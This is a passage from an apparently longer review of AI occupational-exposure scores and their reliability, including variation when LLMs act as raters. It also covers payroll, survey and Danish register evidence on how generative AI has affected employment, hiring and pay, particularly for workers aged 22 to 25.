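Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the score that most later research uses or adapts. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. For each of 19,265 tasks in a Department of Labor database of 1,016 occupations, raters judged whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish in half the time or less at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person who received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

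A task earns one point if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. It earns half a point if halving the time would require someone to build software around the language model, for example to connect it to a company's records. Otherwise it earns nothing. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' points, and tasks that the database calls core count twice as much as supplemental ones.

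Suppose the insurance clerks from the first section have three core tasks and one supplemental task, with these invented ratings:

| Task | Weight | Could AI halve the time? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write replies | 2 | Yes, a chatbot could | 1 |
| Read the customer's file | 2 | Only with software linked to the office's records | 0.5 |
| Telephone customers | 2 | No | 0 |
| Log each letter | 1 | Only with linked software | 0.5 |

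The clerks' score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 7 = 0.5. The weights don't reflect how long each task takes. Of the 30 minutes a clerk spends on each letter, 18 go to writing, 6 to reading and 6 to telephoning. Leaving out the logging, an average weighted by minutes would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7.

The half point is a guess about software that may not exist yet, so Eloundou and colleagues also calculated scores that give these tasks no credit or full credit. The clerks would score 0.29 with no credit and 0.71 with full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate the tasks again and found that most of the difference from the 2023 ratings was in these tasks. With half credit, their index, which they adjusted to match actual use of AI, counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 score does, and with no credit it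 counts more. They point out that no data can settle how much credit is right.

With half credit, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with more than half exposed. They defined exposure as a potential economic effect and did not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, so the figures are not forecasts of job loss, though people often quote them that way.

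Both people and an early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, applied the rules. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed language models' output for OpenAI. They knew what AI could do but had little experience of most occupations, and they often rated general activities without knowing which occupations involved them. One such activity was carrying out financial transactions, which online merchants and casino cashiers both do, though the cashiers must do it in person. The method also takes little account of how important each task is, so barbers scored as fairly exposed.

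People and GPT-4 agreed on about 81 percent of tasks when rating whether a chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes. Much of that agreement could be chance, because each said yes to only about 15 percent of tasks. Two raters who each said yes to a random 15 percent would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly because both said no. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.59 when tasks that needed additional software to reach that time saving earned half a point. Agreement was closer for whole occupations, presumably because some errors cancel out in the average.

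### Patents, abilities and conversations

The economist Michael Webb scored occupations using the text of patents rather than ratings of each task. He compared verb-noun pairs in AI patents, such as "detect fraud", with the pairs in task descriptions. An occupation scores highly if many of the pairs in its tasks also appear in the patents. Webb tested the method on software and industrial robots, whose effects on employment were already documented, before applying it to AI. A patent shows that an inventor was targeting a task, but not that a usable product followed.

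Felten and colleagues based each occupation's score on the human abilities it requires. Online gig workers judged how closely each application of AI, such as image recognition, relates to each ability, such as understanding speech. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) found that a single underlying factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation among the method's more than ten AI applications. That factor is close to the difference between mental and manual work. Across 773 occupations, the score correlates at 0.85 with the mental abilities a job needs and at −0.91 with the manual ones. The Eloundou score follows the same divide and correlates at 0.86 with Felten's. Webb's patent score is unrelated to either.

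None of these methods shows whether anyone actually uses AI for a task. Companies that run chatbots can measure this "observed usage" by matching their customers' conversations to lists of tasks. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, explain how Massenkoff and McCrory did so for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the sample of Claude traffic and Eloundou and colleagues had given it at least half a point. Its exposure is then

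0.5 + 0.5 × (share of uses in which people hand the task to Claude instead of working on it together).

If people hand the writing of insurance clerks' letters over to AI in 60 percent of uses, the writing task scores 0.8. If writing takes 60 percent of a clerk's time and no other task qualifies, the occupation scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Actual occupation scores average 0.08, and the highest is 0.73. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* lists computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts among the most exposed.

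The Anthropic measure partly depends on the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task the earlier raters judged unexposed cannot get a positive score, however much people use Claude for it. Some of the agreement between the two measures is therefore built in.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, scored occupations using 200,000 US conversations with the company's free chatbot, Copilot, from January to September 2024. It separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. When someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is repairing equipment and the AI is teaching. In 40 percent of conversations, the user and the AI had no work activity in common. An occupation scores highly if its activities appear often enough in the conversations, the AI usually completes the request, and the AI can help with much of each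 activity.

The score from Tomlinson and colleagues has a correlation of 0.73 with the Eloundou score, so the 2023 raters were broadly right about where people would find AI useful, though they underestimated some occupations, including proofreaders and software developers. However, Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid occupations, while Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation with pay (0.13). Most occupations involve some work with information, so AI is relevant to low-paid office and sales jobs as well as to lawyers.

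### The record of the 47 percent forecast

The best-known score from before generative AI, and the best test of how well past automation predicted what came next, comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at risk from computers, including computer-controlled robots, probably within a decade or two. They judged some occupations by hand as fully automatable or not automatable, then used a statistical program to relate those judgments to the skills each job required and calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. The 47 percent is the share of people working in occupations with a high probability, not an estimate of how many would lose their jobs.

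Frey and Osborne assumed that jobs would be harder to automate if they required social intelligence, creativity, or skill in perceiving and handling objects. Their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, available from Long Finance, list telemarketers, tax preparers and insurance appraisers among the jobs most at risk. A sketch in the slides gives dishwashing as an example of a job that is easy to automate because it needs little social intelligence, and fashion design as one that is hard to automate because it needs creativity.

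In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) tested the ranking against what happened to workers. They used records from 2010 to 2020 from every state's unemployment insurance office, which list the last occupation of people receiving benefits, to calculate how likely workers in each occupation were to claim. The Frey and Osborne score explained 0.1 percent of the variation in that likelihood. Compared with a model that combined many scores, it underestimated the risk for computer and mathematical workers in California. The score that Arntz and colleagues published in 2016 in response to the forecast, which used a fuller set of each occupation's skills, explained 10.7 percent, the most of any single score.

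Unemployment claims can make an accurate forecast about automation look wrong, because an employer who does not replace retiring clerks causes no claims. Office support work did keep shrinking after 2013, and Frey and Osborne were right to put much of it at high risk. But others also expected it to decline, and the trend was already visible in the computer era.

Frey and Osborne's scores did much worse on generative AI. In the exposure measure from *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), the advance from older machine learning to today's AI agents raised the exposure of computer programmers by about 65 points on a 100-point scale, technical writers by 58 and dishwashers by only 9. Frey and Osborne's reasoning implied nearly the opposite order, because technical writing and software design call for original work and dishwashing does not.

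Frey and Osborne took the limits of the machines of their time as a guide to the future. In 2013 nobody could write down the rules for a good paragraph or a well-designed program, but language models later learned to produce both from examples. Creativity then protected screen work less than it had before, while robots still struggled with wet plates and steep roofs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) found that British high-skill occupations rank 37 percentile points above lower-skilled ones in exposure to generative AI, the reverse of earlier automation. Frey and Osborne's forecast also covered robots, and its longer deadline runs to about 2033, so dishwashers may yet prove to be at risk.

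Some scores from before ChatGPT did better. In 2021, Felten and colleagues published the version that Rai tested, and it ranked occupations in almost the same order as the Eloundou raters did two years later. Both scores largely measure how much mental work a job involves, so a forecaster in 2021 could have come close to that ranking by sorting jobs into desk work and manual work. That rule would have worked because it ignored which kinds of mental work computers had already taken over.

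### Combining scores that disagree

The scores measure different things and rank occupations differently. Frank and colleagues compared scores published between 2003 and 2019 and found that one typically explained only about 7 percent of the variation in another. The closest match, at 49 percent, was between Webb's scores for AI and for software, which share a method. Some pairs were negatively correlated. For example, occupations with high scores for software exposure tended to have workers who used computers less.

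Frank and colleagues found that no single score explained much of the variation in unemployment risk, but all of them together explained 29.1 percent. A model with workers' education and skills, the state and the date explained 57.9 percent, and adding the scores raised this to 76.2 percent. They conclude that each score captures a different part of AI's effect. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same figures for the published version of the study, 29.8 percent for the scores alone and 75.5 percent for the model that includes them.

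But the improvement may have little to do with AI. The records end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and include the start of the pandemic, when people in face-to-face jobs were far more likely to lose work than people in desk jobs. Several scores distinguish those two groups well. A set of measures that describes occupations in many ways should improve a model of unemployment even if automation displaced no workers. The combined model explains past unemployment claims, but the researchers have not shown that it could forecast the effects of a technology that did not yet exist.

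### The same rules, a different rater

Updated versions of the 2023 score depend heavily on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the same rules with three newer models and found that the average exposure of an occupation varied 3.6-fold, from 14 to 51 percent of tasks according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* Pairs of raters agreed on as few as 57 percent of tasks. The share of occupations rated high-risk was 3 percent with one model and 51 percent with another. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Changing the rater also reversed the sign of one estimate of AI's effect on employment in American counties.

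Yin and colleagues also found that the models' rankings barely correlate with each other, but two other studies found high correlations. Henseke and colleagues used nine models to assess work in Britain. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model, but the rank correlations between models were high, from 0.74 to 0.92. Dominski and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between three models' occupation scores.

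The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues reused rules that Eloundou and colleagues had tuned for GPT-4. Henseke and colleagues described the occupation in detail and let each model spread its answer over several ratings. Dominski and colleagues split each task into about five smaller ones. For a tax preparer, "prepare tax returns" became steps such as gathering documents, computing taxable income and authorizing the return. AI can do some of these steps much better than others. When a model has to give a single yes or no for the whole task, its answer depends on which step it weights most, and small changes in the instructions can change that weighting.

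Even a single model's ratings can vary by chance. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that more than 20 percent of task ratings changed when only the temperature was changed, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. When the model was also given relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, fewer than 1.6 percent changed, and the scores moved somewhat closer to observed use of Claude.

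As Henseke and colleagues acknowledge, the models learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal. Henseke and colleagues raised the reliability of their index from 0.75 to 0.96 by averaging several models, but averaging removes only the errors that differ from one model to the next. Lund and colleagues report that models disagree most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work, where a list of tasks is a poor description of what people do.

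An estimate such as "51 percent of occupations are at high risk" depends mostly on who did the rating. It is much safer to say that one occupation is more exposed than another, especially when their scores are far apart.

### Whose conversations count

Measuring exposure with usage records avoids having AI rate itself, but a chatbot's customers don't represent the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American jobs but 32 percent of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent in the version that businesses connect to their own software. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

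The economists rebuilt Anthropic's score ten times with usage data from different periods, products and companies, and estimated the change in employment after 2022 with the same method each time. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Switching from consumer to business data reversed the sign of the estimate, although both sets of conversations were with Claude. When the economists adjusted the occupational mix of users to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 42 percent for Microsoft's data and by 93 percent for Anthropic's, which left the Anthropic estimate too small to distinguish from zero.

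Usage records have another weakness for research on job loss, because they mostly show people who still do the task with help from AI. If the insurance office buys software that writes every letter and lets its clerks go, those clerks will no longer ask a chatbot for help. Conversations about claims letters could then become rarer, unless the new software runs on a model whose traffic the researchers can see. Yin and Ogut conclude that these data are better at showing where AI helps its users than where it replaces workers.

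### Predicting who uses AI

A good exposure score should at least predict which workers use AI. Dominski and colleagues tested whether existing scores do, using Bick and colleagues' quarterly survey of workers. The survey had enough responses for 141 occupations, in which AI use ranged from 5 to 87 percent.

Dominski and colleagues had models rate each task as if AI had stopped improving at each of four stages: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models that work through a problem in steps, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. The score at each stage is the average of the percentage of time AI could save, the percentage of the task it could finish alone, and 100 minus the percentage on which people keep an advantage. For example, if AI could save 60 percent of the time and finish 40 percent of the task alone, and people kept an advantage on 30 percent, the task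 would score (60 + 40 + 70) ÷ 3, or about 57. The average occupation scored 12 for older machine learning, 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents.

| Score | Correlation with reported use of AI at work |
|---|---|
| Older machine learning | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Agents | 0.57 |
| Change from older machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from older machine learning to reasoning models | 0.74 |
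| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, with full credit for software | 0.73 |
| Felten and colleagues' language-model score, 2023 | 0.70 |

In Dominski and colleagues' index, changes in exposure predict use of generative AI considerably better than levels do. They explain that the level at any stage includes what older machine learning could do, which has no relationship with who uses generative AI. Subtracting it leaves the exposure that chatbots and later systems added.

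The Eloundou score, which is a level, predicts use about as well as the changes do, so their comparison does not show that changes are better in general. Its raters judged the AI of early 2023, while the survey answers date from August 2025 to May 2026. AI improved a great deal in between, but the ranking of occupations by how useful people found it apparently changed little. The old score therefore works nearly as well as a new one for ranking occupations, but estimating how much of the economy AI can affect requires a new score.

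A correlation of 0.73 means the score explains about half of the variation in use between occupations. Some of the rest is noise in the survey. For an occupation with 20 respondents, half of whom use AI, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Other causes include employers' rules, workers' tastes and the quality of available software. For example, about 81 percent of computer programmers reported using AI, but only 43 percent of web developers did, though their exposure had risen nearly as much.

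### From exposure to jobs

An exposure score does not show whether workers who use AI will lose work to it. It leaves out demand, so it cannot predict whether customers will buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper. It also treats simple and expert tasks alike. In 1980, a score for exposure to computers would have ranked both accounting clerks and inventory clerks highly, but the number of accounting clerks later fell while the number of inventory clerks rose.

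Everyone in an occupation also gets the same score, although Dominski and colleagues observe that younger workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks. If a new insurance clerk only drafts letters while an experienced one handles difficult telephone calls, AI could take over nearly all of the first clerk's work and little of the second's, but both would have the clerks' score of 0.5. Researchers can compare age groups within an exposed occupation, but they can't predict from the score alone that entrants will do worse than incumbents.

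The largest difficulty in using these scores to study employment is that high-scoring occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. In Dominski and colleagues' data, 63 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have a bachelor's degree, compared with 11 percent in the least exposed quarter, and the average hourly wage is about $46, compared with $21. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Lambert and Schindler that found a correlation of 0.7 between work that people can do remotely and work that generative AI can do. In a simple comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring occupations, anything that has hurt educated office workers since 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom at technology companies, will therefore look like an effect of AI.

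## Payroll and administrative records since 2022

Economists have begun to combine payroll and tax records with scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI. The largest American study finds that employment among young people has fallen well behind in exposed occupations compared with other occupations, while older workers show no such gap. Two economists studying Denmark, who could see which workers use chatbots, found almost no difference in pay or hours between users and non-users. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different people, end at different dates and make different comparisons.

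### What the ADP records contain

ADP runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use a sample of its records to track monthly employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026 with data through June 2026. The sample includes only firms with unbroken records from January 2021, so that new ADP customers are not mistaken for job growth. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people in any given month.

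The economists count full-time workers under 70 and have data on each person's age, base salary and job title. About 30 percent of the titles were missing, and they filled the gaps where they could from the same person's other months. They then ranked occupations by the Eloundou score and split them into fifths with equal numbers of occupations but not of workers. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the results every month, the most exposed fifth had 38 percent of the sample's workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6 percent. The sample also overrepresents large firms and more exposed occupations relative to the country.

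Total employment shows little sign of an effect from AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it rose by about 6 percent in the sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

### How the 19 percent shortfall arises

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10).

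Only about half of that shortfall comes from a fall in the number of jobs in the exposed occupations. The rest comes from growth in the other occupations, and some of that growth may be the same young people working there instead. If each group started with 1,000 people and 50 moved from the exposed group to the other, with no other changes, the groups would end at 950 and 1,050. The formula would then give a shortfall of nearly 10 percent, although nobody was out of work.

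The exposed occupations held about 57 percent of young workers' jobs in 2022, so their decline cut the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points. Young workers' employment ended 1.9 percent below its starting point, while employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent for people aged 35 to 40.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed their headline measure in the 2026 revision. Earlier versions reported a gap of 13 percent and then 16 percent, from a regression that removed shocks affecting a whole firm. Comparing those figures with the revision's 19 percent overstates how fast the gap has grown. On the new measure, it widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The regression still points to a decline within firms, but the size of that decline depends on how the economists clean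 the data.

### Fewer hires, little change in pay

About nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The 19 percent figure therefore compares two almost entirely different sets of people, and employers can shrink an age group like this quickly without dismissing anyone.

In the ADP records, workers of all ages have left their jobs less often since 2022, and young people's departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Hiring rates in the two groups diverged, which suggests that hiring rather than departures explains the gap in young people's employment. This may not hold everywhere, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

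Employment growth also varied with how people in an occupation used AI. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude distinguish between people handing over a task and working on it with the chatbot. The economists compared occupations on both measures and on total use at the same time. In occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing over tasks, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and less than one point lower among those over 40. Working with the chatbot had no clear relationship with young people's employment, and was associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers in their forties.

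Estimates based on usage records can vary a good deal with the source of the conversations, but the result for young workers barely changed when the economists replaced early consumer data with later data that included business traffic.

Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at every age. Starting pay for young hires is not obviously related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed jobs, so they may not show part of the adjustment. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), however, estimates that the extra pay from each year of schooling shrank by about half a percent in exposed occupations, and that a worker there with 16 years of schooling earned about 3 percent less as a result of AI. The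 schooling estimate holds when computer occupations are excluded, but with one of three alternative exposure scores it falls to about a seventh of a percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Education, remote work and interest rates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible reasons why young people lost ground in exposed occupations. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points with margins of error, of how much slower employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. One column uses firms with records back to 2018, and the other uses the larger set with records back to 2021.

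| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 ± 7 | −19.3 ± 6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 ± 8 | −17.4 ± 7 |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 ± 9 | −18.5 ± 9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 ± 10 | −5.9 ± 15 |
| All three together | −8.0 ± 11 | −5.1 ± 15 |

*Interest rates.* The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to rates makes almost no difference to the gap, because the most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

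Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. The estimate barely changes when computer occupations are left out and falls slightly when technology firms are.

Lambert and Schindler, in a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for the fall in junior hiring that others attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. They suggest the results differ because the data differ and because they count juniors by age instead of by a company's coding of seniority. Their best counterevidence is that, among occupations people cannot do at home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in the jobs more exposed to AI, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist.

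The estimate falls by half or more, and becomes hard to distinguish from zero, when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. They suggest that school closures or an oversupply of graduates may have hurt educated young workers, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Alternatively, because AI is especially good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education may remove part of the effect they want to measure. Exposed occupations also fell behind among those where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, which supports the second explanation.

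### A decline that began in 2020

Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. This earlier divergence, which economists call a pre-trend, weakens any claim that ChatGPT caused the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and many others could not. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of the fall came by November 2022, reversing the pandemic gain, and the other 17 came afterwards.

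Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped once the old level was back. That is a fair point, but the same figures show no acceleration. A fall of 13 points in about two and a half years averages a little over 5 points a year, and a fall of 17 points in just over three and a half years averages a little under 5. These averages don't reveal the month when ChatGPT appeared.

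In the notes to its monthly update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of adjustments, and that something other than AI probably caused the earlier declines. An effect of AI is more plausible in 2024 than in late 2022, since few firms could have reorganized hiring around a chatbot in its first months. The lab says it cannot yet definitively attribute the declines to AI.

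### National surveys

The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2.2 points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP gap over the same years was 13.2 points.

In professional services, information and finance, the gap is similar in the two sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs for young people grew much faster than others in the survey but slightly slower in the ADP records. Some of this difference may arise because the Census Bureau changed the survey's weights in 2024 to account for immigration. Without weights, the survey's gap doubles to 4.7 points. Young people may also have taken exposed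 jobs at employers outside ADP's sample. In either case, 19 percent is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

Unemployment figures show even less sign of trouble specific to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the summer of 2026, because graduates look for work in June, July and August and AI had by then spread widely enough to matter. Using the monthly government survey of households, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but have not looked recently raises the rate by nearly two percentage points but does not change the conclusion. Across occupations, unemployment in 2026 had some relationship with the availability of remote work.

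In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute also reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, though the graduates are far more likely to work in exposed occupations. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) do find falling employment in exposed occupations, again only among the young, in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They infer that AI has barely affected the overall unemployment rate.

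A steady unemployment rate does not rule out a loss of entry-level office jobs. When American cities automated their telephone exchanges, young women's employment rate did not measurably fall, because they found work in restaurants and offices. A graduate who cannot find work as an analyst and takes a shop job still counts as employed, even if that lowers their later pay.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

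Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they used AI, rather than relying on exposure scores, which show which jobs it could affect. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers, to answer a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. Everyone in Denmark has a personal identification number, so the economists could link each answer to the tax authorities' monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation.

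They then used difference-in-differences to compare how earnings and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared. Two years later, they found no difference, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction, which for hours is less than 50 minutes of a 40-hour week. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations.

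Work itself changed more. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them at work and 7 percent did so daily. Where the employer encouraged their use, bought a company version and trained staff, 93 percent had used them and 28 percent did so daily, and 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

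Chatbots also created new tasks, such as checking AI's output, drafting rules for its use and fitting it into existing procedures. About 8 percent of users had taken on such tasks without encouragement from their employer, and about 17 percent with it. Some people who had never used a chatbot also reported such tasks. These are small examples of the reinstatement effect, and they occur within existing jobs, so counting occupations does not reveal them.

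Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, especially to become IT support specialists or clerks, jobs for which employers do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. The economists think chatbots may help people enter jobs that would otherwise demand more expertise. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs, which could also explain the link. Too few people moved to affect the average.

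Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations that appears in ADP's American payroll records. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut young people's jobs no more than other workplaces did. Hiring, departures and total pay changed similarly in both groups, even where employers had also paid for tools and training.

### Job flows across industries

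Esposito and Zhang used government counts of job gains and losses at individual workplaces to compare 72 American industries by how exposed their workers are to language models. From late 2022 to early 2026, workplaces that already existed when ChatGPT appeared lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, no faster than in the previous three years, and new workplaces more than made up for the loss. In an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, existing workplaces lost 14.7 percent. The margin of error on the extra 1.1 points is nearly 4 points, so the data show no relationship between exposure and job losses. New workplaces did not add more jobs in exposed industries either.

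This null result is compatible with the ADP findings. About 6 percent of ADP's workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations are aged 22 to 25. If their employment is 19 percent lower than it would have been and nothing else has changed, total employment in those occupations is about 1.2 percent lower. An effect that small, spread across industries that each mix exposed and unexposed jobs, would fall within the margin of error.

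Esposito and Zhang can reject larger and faster effects. In their model, a gain in AI's efficiency spread over only two years could have visibly stalled payrolls, which has not happened. Only a gain spread over about five years or more would be indistinguishable from no effect.

Other work points to growth in firms and jobs. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI helps most with the tasks of starting a firm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, with data through 2024, that found employment grew in exposed sectors. New firms usually start small, which may be why the additional firms do not yet appear in payroll data.

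### Job advertisements

Job advertisements should change in response to AI sooner than headcounts, because employers advertise before they hire. Esposito and Zhang cite a study of nearly all US advertisements from 2019 to March 2025, which found that advertisements for routine roles fell by 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20 percent. This pattern resembles the effect of computers on routine work, although many of the roles that grew have high exposure scores. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites another study that found a relative decline in advertisements for exposed occupations across 110 economies.

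The size of the decline is uncertain. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows the workforce through online profiles and job advertisements. Its September 2026 release puts advertisements in the most exposed occupations 29 percent below those in the least exposed, but in July Revelio Labs had put the gap at 40 percent. A measure that moves 11 points in two months can't support precise claims. Advertisements are also becoming a worse guide to hiring, because for six years employers have been posting more of them for each person they hire.

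Employers can also rewrite a job without cutting it. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to estimate which tasks listed in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 AI could speed up. The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, they attribute 52 percent of the decline to employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, 39.5 percent to employers removing exposed tasks from jobs they still advertised, and the rest to both at once. For senior jobs, the change was mostly in which jobs employers advertised, while for junior jobs employers also changed the tasks, so someone entering an exposed occupation finds fewer openings and a different job.

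Exposure stopped rising months before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the later decline probably has another cause. Even so, the changes to jobs are a reason to distrust scores that give each occupation the same exposure every year.

### Firms that adopt AI

If AI tools replace junior staff, firms that use them should cut junior jobs more than other firms do. Studies disagree about whether this has happened.

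Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters from advertisements for "AI integrators", workers hired to build AI into a firm's work. AI World reports that their data cover 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and that junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. Revelio Labs identified adopters in the same way but found that they expanded junior staff by 6 percent more than non-adopters, senior staff by 31 percent more and total headcount by 27 percent more. Both findings imply that senior workers make up a growing share of adopters' staff, but they differ on whether junior jobs are shrinking.

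Part of the explanation is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and Revelio Labs notes that adopters were already growing faster before they did. A growing firm advertises more jobs of every kind, including AI integrators, so using those ads to identify adopters partly selects firms that were doing well anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is less open to this objection because they asked workers directly about their employers' policies. They found no difference between adopters and non-adopters.

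In French records, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) also finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that report intensive AI use and other firms. It does find that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, and that fewer contracts are ending. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

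### Why the results differ

Age accounts for most of the apparent conflict. Studies that look separately at people in their early twenties tend to find a decline in exposed occupations in the United States, Denmark, France and, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Sweden. Studies of all workers find little decline, and both results can be true because young people are a small part of the workforce.

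Some of the remaining disagreement between the sources comes from when their data end. The Danish records stop in December 2024 and the American Community Survey data stop the same year, when the ADP gap was about two thirds of its mid-2026 size. Chatbots answered questions then, and agents that can finish longer tasks alone spread later. A Danish study with data from 2026 might find larger effects. But the ADP gap was already large in 2024, so the dates cannot explain why the American Community Survey found so little of it.

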